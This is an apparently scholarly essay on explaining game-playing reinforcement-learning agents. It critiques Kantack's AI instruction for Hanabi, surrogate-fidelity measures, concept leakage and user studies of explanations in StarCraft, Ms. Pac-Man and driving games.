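Kantack and colleagues argue that the table of effects, Hᵀ, must have a null space, the set of weight changes that leave every move's value as it was, because it has 20 rows and 12 columns. But a table's shape guarantees a nonzero change of this kind only when it has more columns than rows, and Hᵀ has fewer. Just before this, they also assume that the matrix HHᵀ tends to have full rank, and therefore an inverse, which contradicts their argument. If a change n had no effect on any value, then Hᵀn would be zero, so HHᵀn would be zero, and multiplying by the inverse would give n = 0.

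The full-rank assumption fails in a single Hanabi position. Only one of Cyclone's two misplay factors can apply at a time, depending on whether the team has two strikes. The other is zero for every move, so changing its weight has no effect. Changing either weight can have an effect once the record includes both kinds of position, because the procedure fits all the positions together.

Different weights can still fit the same choices, because a choice shows only which move has the highest value. Doubling every weight, for example, changes no choices. In the two-card example, with the weight for a playable card fixed at 1, any discard weight between 0.5 and 0.9 reproduces both decisions. More data narrows this range. A decision about a 70% card would cut it in half, so a tutor would learn most from positions that the player finds difficult.

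Inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what someone values from what they do, has the same problem. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lists three causes: a reward that is the same for every action makes all behaviour equally good, rescaling a reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, and the observed behaviour may fit two rewards equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out mathematically which rewards remain indistinguishable even with unlimited data.

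Whether this matters depends on what the estimate is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a program that only needs the best policy can use any reward that leads to the same best policies as the true one. AI instruction needs a better estimate, because it tells the player about the weights themselves.

A player may not be adding up weighted factors. Only 40% of Morris and colleagues' participants made choices that fitted a full weighted sum, and the rest took shortcuts such as deciding by a single attribute. A Hanabi player who always plays a card that their partner singles out is following a rule, but a model that gives that factor any sufficiently large weight will predict the same moves. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice*, which infers both weights and strategies from choices such as between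 political candidates, cautions that its fitted weights can't be interpreted directly.

### "Value discards more" than what?

Because only relative weights matter, advice to raise or lower a single weight can be wrong. Kantack and colleagues illustrate AI instruction by comparing the human-like version of Cyclone, which gives a safe discard a weight of 0.1, with the self-play version, which gives it 0.8. They advise the human to value safe discards more. But multiplying all the human-like version's weights by ten would raise its safe discard weight to 1 without changing its choices. The same comparison would then lead them to advise valuing safe discards less.

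Following only the original advice can also make a player's choices less like the agent's, because the advice leaves out the self-play version's much higher weight for a successful play. In the earlier choice between playing a card and safely discarding it, the human-like version needed a chance of success above 55% to play the card, while the self-play version needed only 15%. Raising just the human-like version's discard weight to 0.8 moves its threshold to 90%, further from the self-play version's.

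The full procedure is less vulnerable to this than the illustration, because it starts from the agent's move values and so measures every change on the agent's scale. But its check on shortened advice is still the wrong way round, since it measures whether the agent, altered by the shortened δw, still matches the player. A teacher needs to know whether the player, after following the shortened advice, would choose more like the agent. A program could test this by applying the advice to weights fitted to the player's choices and counting how often the resulting choices match the agent's.

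### Misreading the game and misweighing the factors

A player can also go wrong by misjudging the position. Kantack and colleagues argue that this makes no difference to AI instruction, because changing the weights can compensate for both misperception and poor strategy.

Changing the weight a player gives a factor sometimes corrects for their misjudgment of that factor. If a player consistently estimates the chance that a card is playable at half its true value, doubling the weight they give to playable cards corrects the error exactly in the two-factor model.

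Suppose a player holds one card that is 90% likely to be playable and another that is 20% likely, mixes them up, and plays the wrong one. The published formula raises the value of the 20% card to just above 0.9, and the least-squares fit then increases the agent's weight on playable cards by about 0.17. Reversing this increase gives the player the advice to value playable cards less. The correct smallest change would lead to advice to value them more, which is harmless but doesn't help a player who mixed up two cards.

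The algebra supports the equivalence in only one direction. For any difference in weights, some set of errors about the moves' effects would change the values in one position in exactly the same way, although some of those errors might imply impossible probabilities. But errors can shift 20 move values in any pattern, and twelve weights can't reproduce every pattern, so the equation that Kantack and colleagues offer gives only the closest fit. The same weights also have to apply in every position, while a lapse of memory may happen only once.

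### The simulated trainee

Kantack and colleagues tested the procedure on a copy of the self-play version of Cyclone, with the weight for a safe discard raised from 0.8 to 10. After applying 40 rounds of instructions, the copy reached 68% agreement with its target. Its discard weight fell but levelled off at a value other than 0.8. Some weights that had started out the same as the self-play version's drifted away from them, including the one for discarding an unneeded card.

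Kantack and colleagues write in the text that the trainee learns to match the 376 recorded human decisions, but in the figure caption they write that it learns to match the self-play version. The score makes more sense as agreement with the human decisions, because they compare it with the 64% that their earlier search achieved. It would be a poor score for agreement with the self-play version, since restoring one weight would bring the trainee to 100%. But 0.8 is the correct discard weight only if the self-play version is the target.

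If the target was the human record, the trainee matched about 256 decisions, about 14 more than the human-like version did, and the calculation took minutes instead of hours. Kantack and colleagues don't mention setting any decisions aside for testing, so the improvement may partly reflect a closer fit to one person's quirks. On this reading, the simulation also tests only how well the procedure can infer a player's weights. It doesn't test how well the procedure can teach a person, who, unlike a program, can't apply a twelve-part numerical correction exactly.

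Kantack and colleagues interpret the drifting weights as showing that different strategies can produce the same choices, as happens in the two-card example. The procedure stops at a discard weight of 0.507 because the agent then matches both of the player's choices, even if the player's real weight is 0.8. If the agent instead starts with a discard weight of 10, five rounds raise its weight on playable cards from the correct value of 1 to about 11.1 and leave the incorrect discard weight unchanged. The agent again matches both choices.

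### The experiment with people

The 2021 paper includes no human trainees. Kantack and colleagues mention a human experiment in the abstract of a version published in June 2022, and Johns Hopkins APL described it in a news article that month. The experiment compared three kinds of feedback. Instructions addressed the player's reasoning, for example by advising them to pay closer attention to opportunities to discard. Suggestions recommended a move, such as playing the right-most card. Corrections also told players what to do, apparently after they had already chosen.

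All the groups improved, but the instruction group's decisions improved significantly more than the others', even though players asked for instruction least often. The team gave players advice such as "value discards a little more" rather than a figure such as 0.65, and Kantack reports that this wording seemed to work better.

AI instruction needed this result, but neither the abstract nor the article gives the number of participants, how the team measured improvement, or how large the difference was. It's also unclear how players ended up in each group and whether the team tested them without help. Testing without help matters because a player can follow suggestions successfully without learning anything. *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) accounts for this when training an AI coach. It treats the learner as willing to rely on the coach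 for a better result, and rewards the coach only for what the learner can do independently.

### Other ways to turn choices into advice

Two years before AI instruction, *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning* (Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes) presented a robot that inferred what a human partner didn't know about a task. The method divides the reward into parts and assumes the person knows some of them and plays sensibly based on those. It trains a policy for each possible combination of known parts and finds the combination whose policy best explains the person's moves. It then simulates what would happen if the person learned one more part, and tells them about the part that would help most.

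With n parts there are 2ⁿ combinations, so the method becomes impractical as n grows. It also can't represent someone who knows about a factor but gives it too little weight, the case AI instruction addresses. Both methods can misclassify a false belief as a wrong priority. Tabrez and colleagues attribute poor moves to an incomplete understanding of the reward, but cite other work that attributes them to a wrong idea of how actions affect the world.

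They tested the robot on a Sudoku-like puzzle with coloured blocks. It warned players who were about to make the puzzle unsolvable, and told some of them which rule they would end up breaking. Of the 10 players who heard only the warning, 8 still made the puzzle unsolvable, compared with 2 of the 10 who also heard the reason. A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, even with 20 players. Several players in the warning-only group said they hadn't trusted the robot because the move looked valid to them. The test shows that giving a reason at the right moment helps, but not whether the robot had correctly inferred what each player was missing.

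*Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* selects the short tip that best closes the gap between people's actions and the best policy, giving priority to the actions that matter most for performance. AI instruction counts every disagreement equally, so an unimportant discard can influence the advice as much as a move that loses the game. In randomised experiments with a virtual kitchen, the paper's tips significantly improved people's performance.

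Another option is to change the learner's rewards without discussing weights. In *Reward Shaping for Human Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), two experts played a game of touching targets before they disappeared, with every target worth one point. If an expert always went for nearby targets, the method inferred a high reward for nearness. The inferred rewards significantly improved other players' expected performance. The researchers tend to regard these rewards as information about the experts' behaviour, regardless of what the experts had in mind.

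Showing people how an agent behaves also avoids numbers, and *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) suggests it for rewards that are hard to express in a few readable features. But people may misinterpret the behaviour they see. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that learns a task's reward from human demonstrations and can identify the feature it is least sure about. When the robot named that feature, nearly all participants reported emphasising it in their next demonstrations. When they only watched the robot's behaviour, they often misidentified the feature.

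## Testing whether the explanation matches what the agent does

Advice about weights is useful only if the weights describe how the agent actually plays. Even a clear, plausible factor explanation can be wrong about the agent. Fidelity is how closely an explanation matches the agent, but researchers measure very different things under that name. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines fidelity as the drop in an agent's performance when researchers remove the features that an explanation marks as critical. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) define it as the share of states in which a surrogate and the agent choose the same move.

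### Four questions behind one word

It helps to ask four separate questions:

- Does a model built from the factors choose the same moves as the agent?
- Do the weighted changes add up to the agent's preference?
- Do the predicted changes in the factors come true?
- If somebody alters a factor, does the move change as the explanation implies?

An explanation can pass one test and fail another. In CliffWorld, HRA's bars added up exactly to the agent's preference for staying put, but they predicted gold that the agent never collected. Similarly, a surrogate's terms add up exactly to its own score, but that score may differ from the agent's.

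A model can also match an agent's moves while relying on different factors. In Pong, a model based on the ball's height could match almost every move of an agent that relies on the opponent's paddle, so Delfosse and colleagues had to hide the paddle to tell the two apart.

### What Cyclone's 64.2% measures

The human-like version of Cyclone matched 64.2% of Kantack's 376 recorded decisions. This figure measures how closely Cyclone's equation matches a person's decisions, not how accurately it explains Cyclone's own. The equation matches Cyclone's decisions exactly because Cyclone calculates it to choose its moves.

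For Cyclone itself, three of the four questions have simple answers. Cyclone always uses the equation to choose its move, the full list of weighted changes always adds up, and anyone can calculate what changing a factor will do. In the earlier choice between playing a card and discarding it, raising the card's chance of being playable from 0.4 to 0.6 puts it above the human-like version's threshold of 0.55, so Cyclone switches from discarding to playing.

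The explanations are weakest in their predicted changes, which may not come true because Cyclone's figures for the partner's next move aren't true probabilities. An explanation can correctly report that Cyclone gave a partner's play a 100% chance, even though the partner often does something else. One could test these forecasts by collecting all the cards to which Cyclone gave, say, a 50% chance and counting how many the partner played.

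As a description of Kantack, the equation is much less certain. If the 376 decisions were a random sample of his play, the standard error would be

√(0.642 × 0.358 / 376) ≈ 0.025

which gives a 95% margin of about 5 percentage points either way, or a range from 59% to 69%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because decisions from the same game tend to resemble one another.

The estimate is also likely to be too high, because Kantack tuned the weights on the same decisions he used to calculate it. Each experiment kept the weights that scored best, and part of their advantage is luck that won't carry over to new games. He could have checked this by dividing the record into ten parts, fitting the weights to nine, testing them on the tenth, and repeating this until each part had served as the test.

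Whether 64.2% is a good score depends on what it is compared with. A random choice among 20 moves would match about 5% of the time, but a simple rule such as "play any card your partner has singled out" might match many of the decisions. Kantack doesn't report a comparison with such a rule.

In chess, the Maia-3 network from *Chessformer* (2026) predicts 57.1% of people's moves over 884,049 positions, the best result among the models compared. Maia-3 has 79 million adjustable numbers and Cyclone has twelve weights, but their scores don't show which predicts people better, because the games and the tests differ. The chess test leaves out the first ten moves, which are easy to memorise, and uses games by many players, all played outside the period that supplied the training data. Neither model could realistically reach 100%, because people don't always make the same choice in the same position.

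### Why average agreement can mislead

Many positions have an obvious move, such as recapturing a queen, and a surrogate can match the agent in all of these but still fail wherever the choice is difficult. Suppose two surrogates each match an agent in 90 of 100 chess positions, an agreement rate of 90%. In the other 10, the first surrogate's moves are each 0.01 pawns worse than the agent's, and the second's are each 3 pawns worse. Their average losses over all 100 positions are 0.001 and 0.3 pawns. Reporting the average loss in action value alongside the agreement rate would show this difference.

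In an extreme case from experiments by Qian and colleagues, one Ms. Pac-Man agent took the same action throughout its games, so every surrogate matched it perfectly. That agreement doesn't measure the surrogates' quality.

In *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020), Pouget, Chockler and colleagues measured how many of an agent's decisions matter. They ran many games in which the agent repeated its previous action in a random selection of states. A state ranked highly if the agent tended to succeed when it made its own choice there and to fail when it repeated its previous action. They then let the agent choose only in the highest-ranked states and repeat its previous action everywhere else.

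The agent kept 90% of its original score while making its own choice on only 42% of steps in Pong and 22% in CartPole. In CartPole, the pole was usually near the centre, where the choice mattered little, and the important decisions came when it was close to falling. A surrogate could therefore match most of the agent's ordinary moves and still let the pole fall.

In Atlantis and StarGunner, however, the agent had to make its own choice on 99% of steps to keep 90% of its score, and in several other games the method never reached 90%. Pouget and colleagues attribute some of the poor results to their test games, which did not include many of the states the agent later encountered.

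Important moments can also look uneventful. In *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026) trained an adversary to disturb a robot's actions slightly, and rated each state by how much the disturbance raised the risk of failure. When the robot picked up a hammer, the rating peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, before it touched anything. Simpler ratings based on distance or on differences between action values missed this moment. Robots trained to imitate experts were more successful when the highly rated states were given more weight in training.

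Checking agreement only in important states can overstate how closely a surrogate matches the agent. Pouget and colleagues found that a strong and a weak CartPole agent chose the same action in 80% of the top tenth of states ranked by importance, and differed mostly in the lower-ranked ones. A surrogate that matched the strong agent in 80% of the important states might therefore be no closer to it than the weak agent was. Agreement rates for both important and lower-ranked states are more informative than either rate alone.

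### Surrogates that match moves but not results

Qian and colleagues trained three kinds of surrogate (decision trees, logistic regression and linear regression) on the states each agent visited and the actions it took there. Logistic regression calculates a weighted sum for each action and chooses the action with the highest sum. Linear regression calculates a single sum and rounds it to the nearest action number, which makes little sense when the numbering is arbitrary.

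In Lunar Lander, the surrogate that agreed with the agent more often earned less. Here are the results for an agent trained with DQN:

| Surrogate | Same action as the agent | Reward, as a share of the agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.0% | 45.6% |
| Logistic regression | 73.0% | 198.4% |

The linear surrogate earned −1471% of the agent's reward. A figure this extreme suggests that the agent itself earned little, which would exaggerate all these percentages.

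An earlier version of the method produced the same kind of mismatch. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Ms. Pac-Man surrogate that agreed with its agent 82.9% of the time but performed poorly. A Road Runner surrogate agreed with its agent only 54.7% of the time but outperformed it.

A surrogate's errors add up over a game. If matches were independent, a surrogate with a 78% agreement rate would match ten moves in a row only 8% of the time. Once it plays a different move, it may also reach states that the agent never visited, so its training data doesn't cover them. An agreement rate measured on the agent's own games doesn't include these states.

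A model that predicts an agent's choices almost perfectly may still perform poorly when it acts on its own. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (Bewley, 2020) describes an earlier experiment in which decision trees imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees were more than 99.9% accurate on unseen data, but medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes.

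### Interpreting the old agent or building a new one

Qian and colleagues conclude that reward should be the main measure of a surrogate and agreement a secondary one. Bewley argues that the right measure depends on what the surrogate is for. People who want a readable replacement for the agent should judge the surrogate by how well it plays, but people who want to understand the existing agent should judge it by how closely it matches that agent. A surrogate that plays better may be worse for understanding the agent because it hides the agent's faults.

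Zhi-Hua Zhou described the conflict between fidelity and good play in 2004, in work on extracting rules from neural networks. If an agent makes a mistake in some position, a surrogate can either copy the mistake, which improves its fidelity, or correct it, which improves its play. Zhou therefore recommended choosing one aim and ignoring the other. Bewley agrees, and finds several studies that trained a surrogate for one aim and evaluated it by the other.

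Bewley would not test an interpretive surrogate by its reward. That seems too strict, because a large difference in reward shows that the surrogate and the agent behave differently over whole games. But the test should compare the surrogate's reward with the agent's, not with the highest possible reward. By that standard, the decision tree in the Lunar Lander table is a better model of the agent than logistic regression, although it lands less successfully. Its reward differs from the agent's by about 54 percentage points, compared with about 98 for logistic regression. Equal rewards wouldn't prove that two policies are alike, since different styles of play can earn the same score.

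Fidelity also depends on which states the researcher uses to measure it. Bewley distinguishes the states the agent visits, those the surrogate visits when it plays, and those chosen for a particular question. An explanation of the agent should normally use the states the agent visits. A surrogate trained mainly on the states it reaches itself may play better, but its rules partly describe situations the agent never faces.

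### Altering a factor

When factors normally change together, a researcher can't tell from ordinary play which one affects the agent's choice, and has to alter one of them, as in the earlier example of changing king safety inside a chess network. The researcher can use the explanation to predict the result. If a move led by 0.2 because king safety added 0.5 and the other factors subtracted 0.3, then removing the king safety advantage should leave the move 0.3 behind. Altering a different factor by a similar amount provides a control, since any disturbance of that size might change the agent's move.

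The Go agents in *Prism* show what such tests can establish. *Prism* starts with an agent trained on a board of 7 × 7 points. For each position, the agent's network produces a list of 128 numbers, and a clustering program sorts these lists into 64 groups, called "concepts" and identified only by number. A new policy then learns to choose moves from the concept number alone.

*Prism* tested whether the concepts affect play by replacing the concept in each of 500 positions with five others, one at a time, for a total of 2,500 overrides. The agent chose a different move in 69.4% of them. In the median position, four of the five overrides changed the move, but in some positions the concept made little difference, probably because few good alternatives were legal.

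*Prism* presents this as proof that the concepts cause the agent's moves, with a p-value of 8.6 × 10⁻⁸⁶. That value matches a test of whether more than half of the overrides change the move, but 50% has no special meaning here. The test isn't needed to show causation, because the new policy receives only the concept number. The 69.4% measures how often two concepts lead to different moves. It doesn't test an explanation such as "the agent played here to save a group of stones", because the concepts have no names that someone could use to predict the new move.

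The overrides also test the new policy, not the original agent. The two have similar win rates (99.1% and 98.5% for one agent), but they may still choose different moves.

### What the removal test measured

*Prism* also disabled one concept at a time. Whenever that concept came up, the policy played a random legal move. Without any removal, it won every game against GnuGo, an open-source Go program. These were the largest losses, with 500 games for each concept:

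| Concept | Points of win rate lost | Share of positions |
|---|---|---|
| C16 | 48.2 | 15.4% |
| C47 | 9.4 | 33.0% |
| C29 | 9.4 | 6.3% |
| C6 | 7.2 | 4.6% |

How often the agent uses a concept is therefore a poor guide to the concept's importance. C47 came up about twice as often as C16, but removing it reduced performance only about a fifth as much. Removing C47 also did no more harm than removing C29, which came up a fifth as often as C47. An explanation that ranked concepts by frequency of use would wrongly put C47 first.

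However, a random move does more than remove information. The 48.2-point loss measures how much random play hurts the agent in C16's positions, and random play would hurt it badly in any position where only one move saves the game. We therefore can't tell from the loss what C16 represents or why the agent's usual reply is good. Replacing C16 with a similar concept would disturb the agent less and might show which distinction matters.

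One reason for caution is that *Prism* reports three concepts whose removal raised the win rate, which is impossible if the policy already won every game. Another is that GnuGo seems easy to exploit on such a small board. A different agent's policy won 98% of its games even though its network assigned the same concept to every position.

The concepts depend on where the clustering starts. When *Prism* repeated the clustering from different random starting points, the groupings had an average similarity of 0.214, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 is what chance would produce. A second run might have no concept that corresponds exactly to C16. The method failed in the Atari game Breakout, where the reward per life fell from 15.1 to 0.3, no better than random play, because the groups didn't capture how the ball was moving.

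Sun and colleagues ran a similar test on one of their StarCraft teams, which won every game when left alone. They forced one concept at a time to its lowest or highest value:

| Concept | Win rate at 0 | Win rate at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| C9 | 0% | 30% |
| C11 | 0% | 60% |
| C14 | 10% | 70% |

The team clearly needs these concepts to vary. But each figure comes from only ten games, so the difference between 60% and 70% is not meaningful. Holding a concept at one value for a whole battle may also create combinations that never occurred in training, and the team might lose for that reason. Changing the concept at a single moment and predicting the next move would be a better test of an explanation.

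### Leakage

An explanation can pass all these tests and still mislead if a factor's score contains information that isn't in its name. Researchers call this leakage. Suppose a Pong agent has a concept called "the ball is above my paddle", with a score from 0 to 1. During training, the agent might learn to output 0.95 when the opponent's paddle is high and 0.75 when it is low. Both scores mean yes, so the concept is still perfectly accurate. But the policy can use the difference between them to react to the opponent, while the explanation includes only the ball.

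Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) give a medical example in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*. A program recommends cancer treatment from concepts such as tumour grade, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. If no concept covers the spread, the program may learn to encode it in the score for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly erase that information.

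As this example suggests, an incomplete list of concepts encourages leakage. Training that rewards good final answers much more than accurate concepts also encourages it. Graded scores make leakage possible because they can carry extra information. Parisini and colleagues explain that leakage can't occur if the program learns the concepts separately from the task and passes on only a yes or no for each concept.

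Leakage may have contributed to Raman and colleagues' results with graded concept scores. Lin and colleagues' agents are partly protected because errors in the action value don't alter the factor predictions, but a graded prediction can still carry extra information by accident.

### How to detect leakage

Most tests for leakage were designed for programs that classify images or tables of data. To apply them to a game, one would replace the class with the agent's move.

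One test replaces the program's own concept scores with the true value of every concept. If the program then does worse, it was relying on information in the scores other than the concepts themselves, which is called leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two image classifiers that both predicted concepts and classes with perfect accuracy. When given the true values, one did as well as a model trained on those values, and the other fell 67 percentage points short. A large drop reliably indicates leakage, but leakage can also occur without a drop.

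Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly. Their score for a concept is

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y))

where ĉ is the program's score for the concept, c is the true value, and y is the class or move. H(y) is the uncertainty about y, and I is the amount by which knowing the concept reduces it. As an invented example, suppose an agent moves up half the time and down half the time, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the true value of "the ball is above my paddle" removes 0.4 bits and the agent's score removes 0.7, the leakage is 0.3.

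Over eight datasets, this measure had correlations of 0.49 to 0.84 with the drop in the true-value test. *CBM-Bench* (2026), a set of standard tests for concept-based models, uses the measure. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a similar check that compares the accuracy of two simple classifiers, one trained on the true concepts and the other on the program's scores.

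Another test is to shuffle the concept labels among the training examples and retrain the program. The labels then carry no information about the right answer, so a program that still answers well must be leaking other information through the concepts. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026), the new model showed no sign of leakage in this test or the true-value test, while an older one leaked strongly through its graded scores.

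A low leakage score can also be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one type of model scored only 0.0017, compared with 0.1084 for the leakiest, because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the answer from the image. Its concepts therefore didn't explain its answers. Overriding the concepts would reveal this, so a leakage test works best together with an override test.

Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that some models do substantially worse if they can use only their concepts. According to *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026), leakage can be benign if it harms neither a model's performance nor people's ability to correct its concepts. That may be enough for someone who mainly wants a program that works and accepts corrections, but the explanation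 can still be incomplete. A player who reads "the ball is above the paddle" doesn't learn that the opponent's position also affected the move.

### Which test answers which question

| Question | Test | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does the factor model choose the same moves? | Agreement rate on new positions, with the average loss in action value | It may choose them for different reasons |
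| Do the numbers add up to the agent's preference? | Add every weighted change and compare the total with the difference in action value | The forecasts may be false |
| Do the predicted changes come true? | Play the game out many times after each move and compare the results with the forecasts | The agent may not use those factors |
| Does altering a factor alter the move as implied? | Change one factor, predict the new move, and compare with a control | The altered state may never occur in real play |
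| Does the factor's score contain only what its name mentions? | Substitute true values, shuffle the labels, or calculate the leakage score | The agent may bypass the factor |

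## Whether people understand and predict the agent better

An explanation can match the agent perfectly and still not help the person reading it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help people describe or predict the agent's behaviour, whether they make people feel satisfied or trust the agent, and whether they help people play better themselves. An explanation that improves one of these outcomes often doesn't improve the others.

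### Saliency maps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, recruited 124 people at Oregon State University who had never taken an AI course. They built a small strategy game in which the agent attacks one of four areas of the map. The agent gains points for damaging enemies and loses points when it or its allies are damaged. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars that split each action value into six types, a third saw both, and a control group saw neither.

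At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted what the agent would attack. They then saw its choice and their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions, and the researchers scored these descriptions.

The group that saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement. When the researchers compared everyone who saw reward bars with everyone who didn't, the bars made a significant difference (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = 0.086).

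The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent. Eight participants, all of whom had seen the bars, noticed that the agent predicted heavy penalties for harming its allies even when it attacked an enemy. The agent had learned with a form of SARSA, so its predictions took into account the random attacks it made while exploring, as drSARSA's do.

Prediction accuracy varied widely between decision points and didn't improve with practice. At three of the 14 points, the group with both explanations predicted worst and the control group best. At one of these, a control participant correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while people with both explanations tried to account for everything they had seen. With four possible targets, six reward types and five kinds of saliency map, they could have 24 bars and 120 maps to consider. This group also accounted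 for 63% of the times a participant ran out of time.

### Reading an agent's priorities from reward bars

*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) combined reward bars with policy summaries, which show how an agent plays in a small selection of states. One kind of summary, HIGHLIGHTS, used states where the agent's action values differ most between moves, and the other used a random selection from the agent's games. Each participant saw one kind of summary, either as short videos without reward bars or as still images with them.

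The participants, 127 for a driving game and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man, judged the priorities of several agents. For each pair of rewards, they chose the one they thought the agent prioritized. One driving agent, for example, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for being in the right-hand lane.

Reward bars significantly improved participants' answers in both games. HIGHLIGHTS alone helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and adding it to the bars made no significant difference overall, though it may have helped with close comparisons. For the agent that slightly preferred speeding up to changing lanes, 55% of answers were correct with HIGHLIGHTS and bars, and 44% with random states and bars, but the margins of error overlap.

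Septon and colleagues acknowledge that the task suited the bars especially well, because participants had to answer questions about the same priorities that the bars display. In Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers had also determined the correct answers partly from the agents' action values, which are the source of the bars. Participants in that game saw bars only for the chosen move, so a tall bar didn't necessarily mean that its reward type had influenced the choice.

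These agents also used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so their bars could include rewards they would never collect, like the gold in CliffWorld. The study shows that people can read priorities from a chart, but participants didn't have to predict a move.

### Causal explanations in StarCraft II

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, did ask people to predict the agent's moves. Their explanations follow a chain of causes from a move to the agent's goals. For example, the answer to why the agent built supply depots instead of barracks is that having more supply depots serves its goal of destroying more enemy units and buildings. The researchers drew the chains by hand, and the method learned the size of each effect from the agent's games.

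The experiment had 120 participants, divided evenly between four conditions: causal explanations, more detailed causal explanations, explanations that named a relevant variable the move was likely to increase, and video with no explanation. Participants watched five clips of a simplified StarCraft II game, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. They scored 2 points for a correct answer and 1 for "I don't know".

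| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal group scored significantly higher than the relevant-variables group (p = 0.034) and the no-explanation group (p = 0.006). The gain over no explanation was a little more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. Adding detail didn't help, and the detailed version was not significantly better than no explanation.

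Participants rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but didn't rate them significantly better for understanding. Trust in the agent didn't differ significantly between the groups. Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If so, we shouldn't expect a good explanation to increase trust, and any increase would have been misplaced.

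These explanations also describe the game more than the agent. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which builds on the same method, points out that they explain why an action makes sense, not why the agent took it. People can apparently use them to predict a competent agent, but the explanations could mislead people about an agent that makes mistakes.

### What people mention in their own explanations

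*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* collected 240 explanations of a StarCraft II agent from 30 people to find out what natural explanations contain. The participants mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game most often, followed by time, especially something the agent would do later. One person wrote that the agent would want barracks so that it could train soldiers to attack.

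A list of factor changes usually leaves out this link. It may show that barracks increase the expected damage to the enemy without showing that they make it possible to train soldiers. The researchers therefore added the later action to the causal explanation and called the result a distal explanation. They tested it on 90 people, each of whom saw all three kinds of explanation, one in each of three scenarios:

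| Scenario | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack an enemy base | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue a missing unit | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Build together with the agent | 46% | 50% | 81% |

The figures are the shares of questions that people answered correctly. Distal explanations were significantly better than none in every scenario, but better than causal ones only in the joint building task. That task asked people what they would do next, rather than what the agent would do. Knowing which step the agent is preparing for is especially useful to a partner who has to support it, although the study didn't establish that this was the reason. Ratings of the explanations also showed a clear advantage for the distal version only when people worked with the agent.

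### Studies from 2025 and 2026

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) removed the need to draw the causal graph by hand. Experts still choose the factors, which are counts of each type of unit in the paper's strategy game. The method then learns from recorded games how a change in one count affects the others. In one position, the graph showed that a new barracks would lead to more ranged units, which would reduce the enemy's heavy units.

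Eight experienced strategy players answered questions about what would happen a few steps later. They got 8 out of 8 right with the graphs and 4 out of 8 without them, although without the graphs they could still look back at earlier states and see how much each feature contributed to the agent's choice. Zhang and colleagues present the study as exploratory. With so few answers, a two-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08, so the difference could be due to chance.

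The players also rated the graphs highly for trust, but no group rated the agent without the graphs, so it's unclear whether they increased trust. One expert initially read a loop between two types of unit as a contradiction, but it represented a trade-off, since producing more of one left less for the other.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) separates the possible benefits of explanations more carefully. Its trial randomly assigned 70 people to see explanations or not. It had separate hypotheses about whether people could recognise why an agent failed and about their satisfaction, trust and mental effort.

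This separation matters even more for explanations that a language model puts into words. *TalkToAgent* presents natural language as an interactive and accessible way to explain an agent, and text does spare people from interpreting a chart. But fluent text could make people more satisfied without helping them predict the agent's moves. The 2024 chess commentary study that used probes had players judge whether the comments were correct, which doesn't test what the players learned. A better test would show one group the factor changes as a chart and another group the same changes as text, then ask both groups to predict moves.

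### Feeling informed and playing better

Septon and colleagues found that people's satisfaction with an explanation was a poor indicator of how well they performed. In the driving game, confidence and satisfaction were about the same in every group, although people who saw reward bars answered more accurately. In Ms. Pac-Man, people who saw HIGHLIGHTS videos without bars were about as satisfied as those with bars, but were worse at identifying the agent's priorities.

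Playing better requires more than predicting the agent, because a person may be able to predict an agent without being able to find its moves alone. SARFA's saliency maps helped people solve chess puzzles, but they could have worked as hints without teaching anything. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts and the people who received AI instruction solved new problems or made better decisions afterwards, although neither experiment fully isolated the effect of the explanation.

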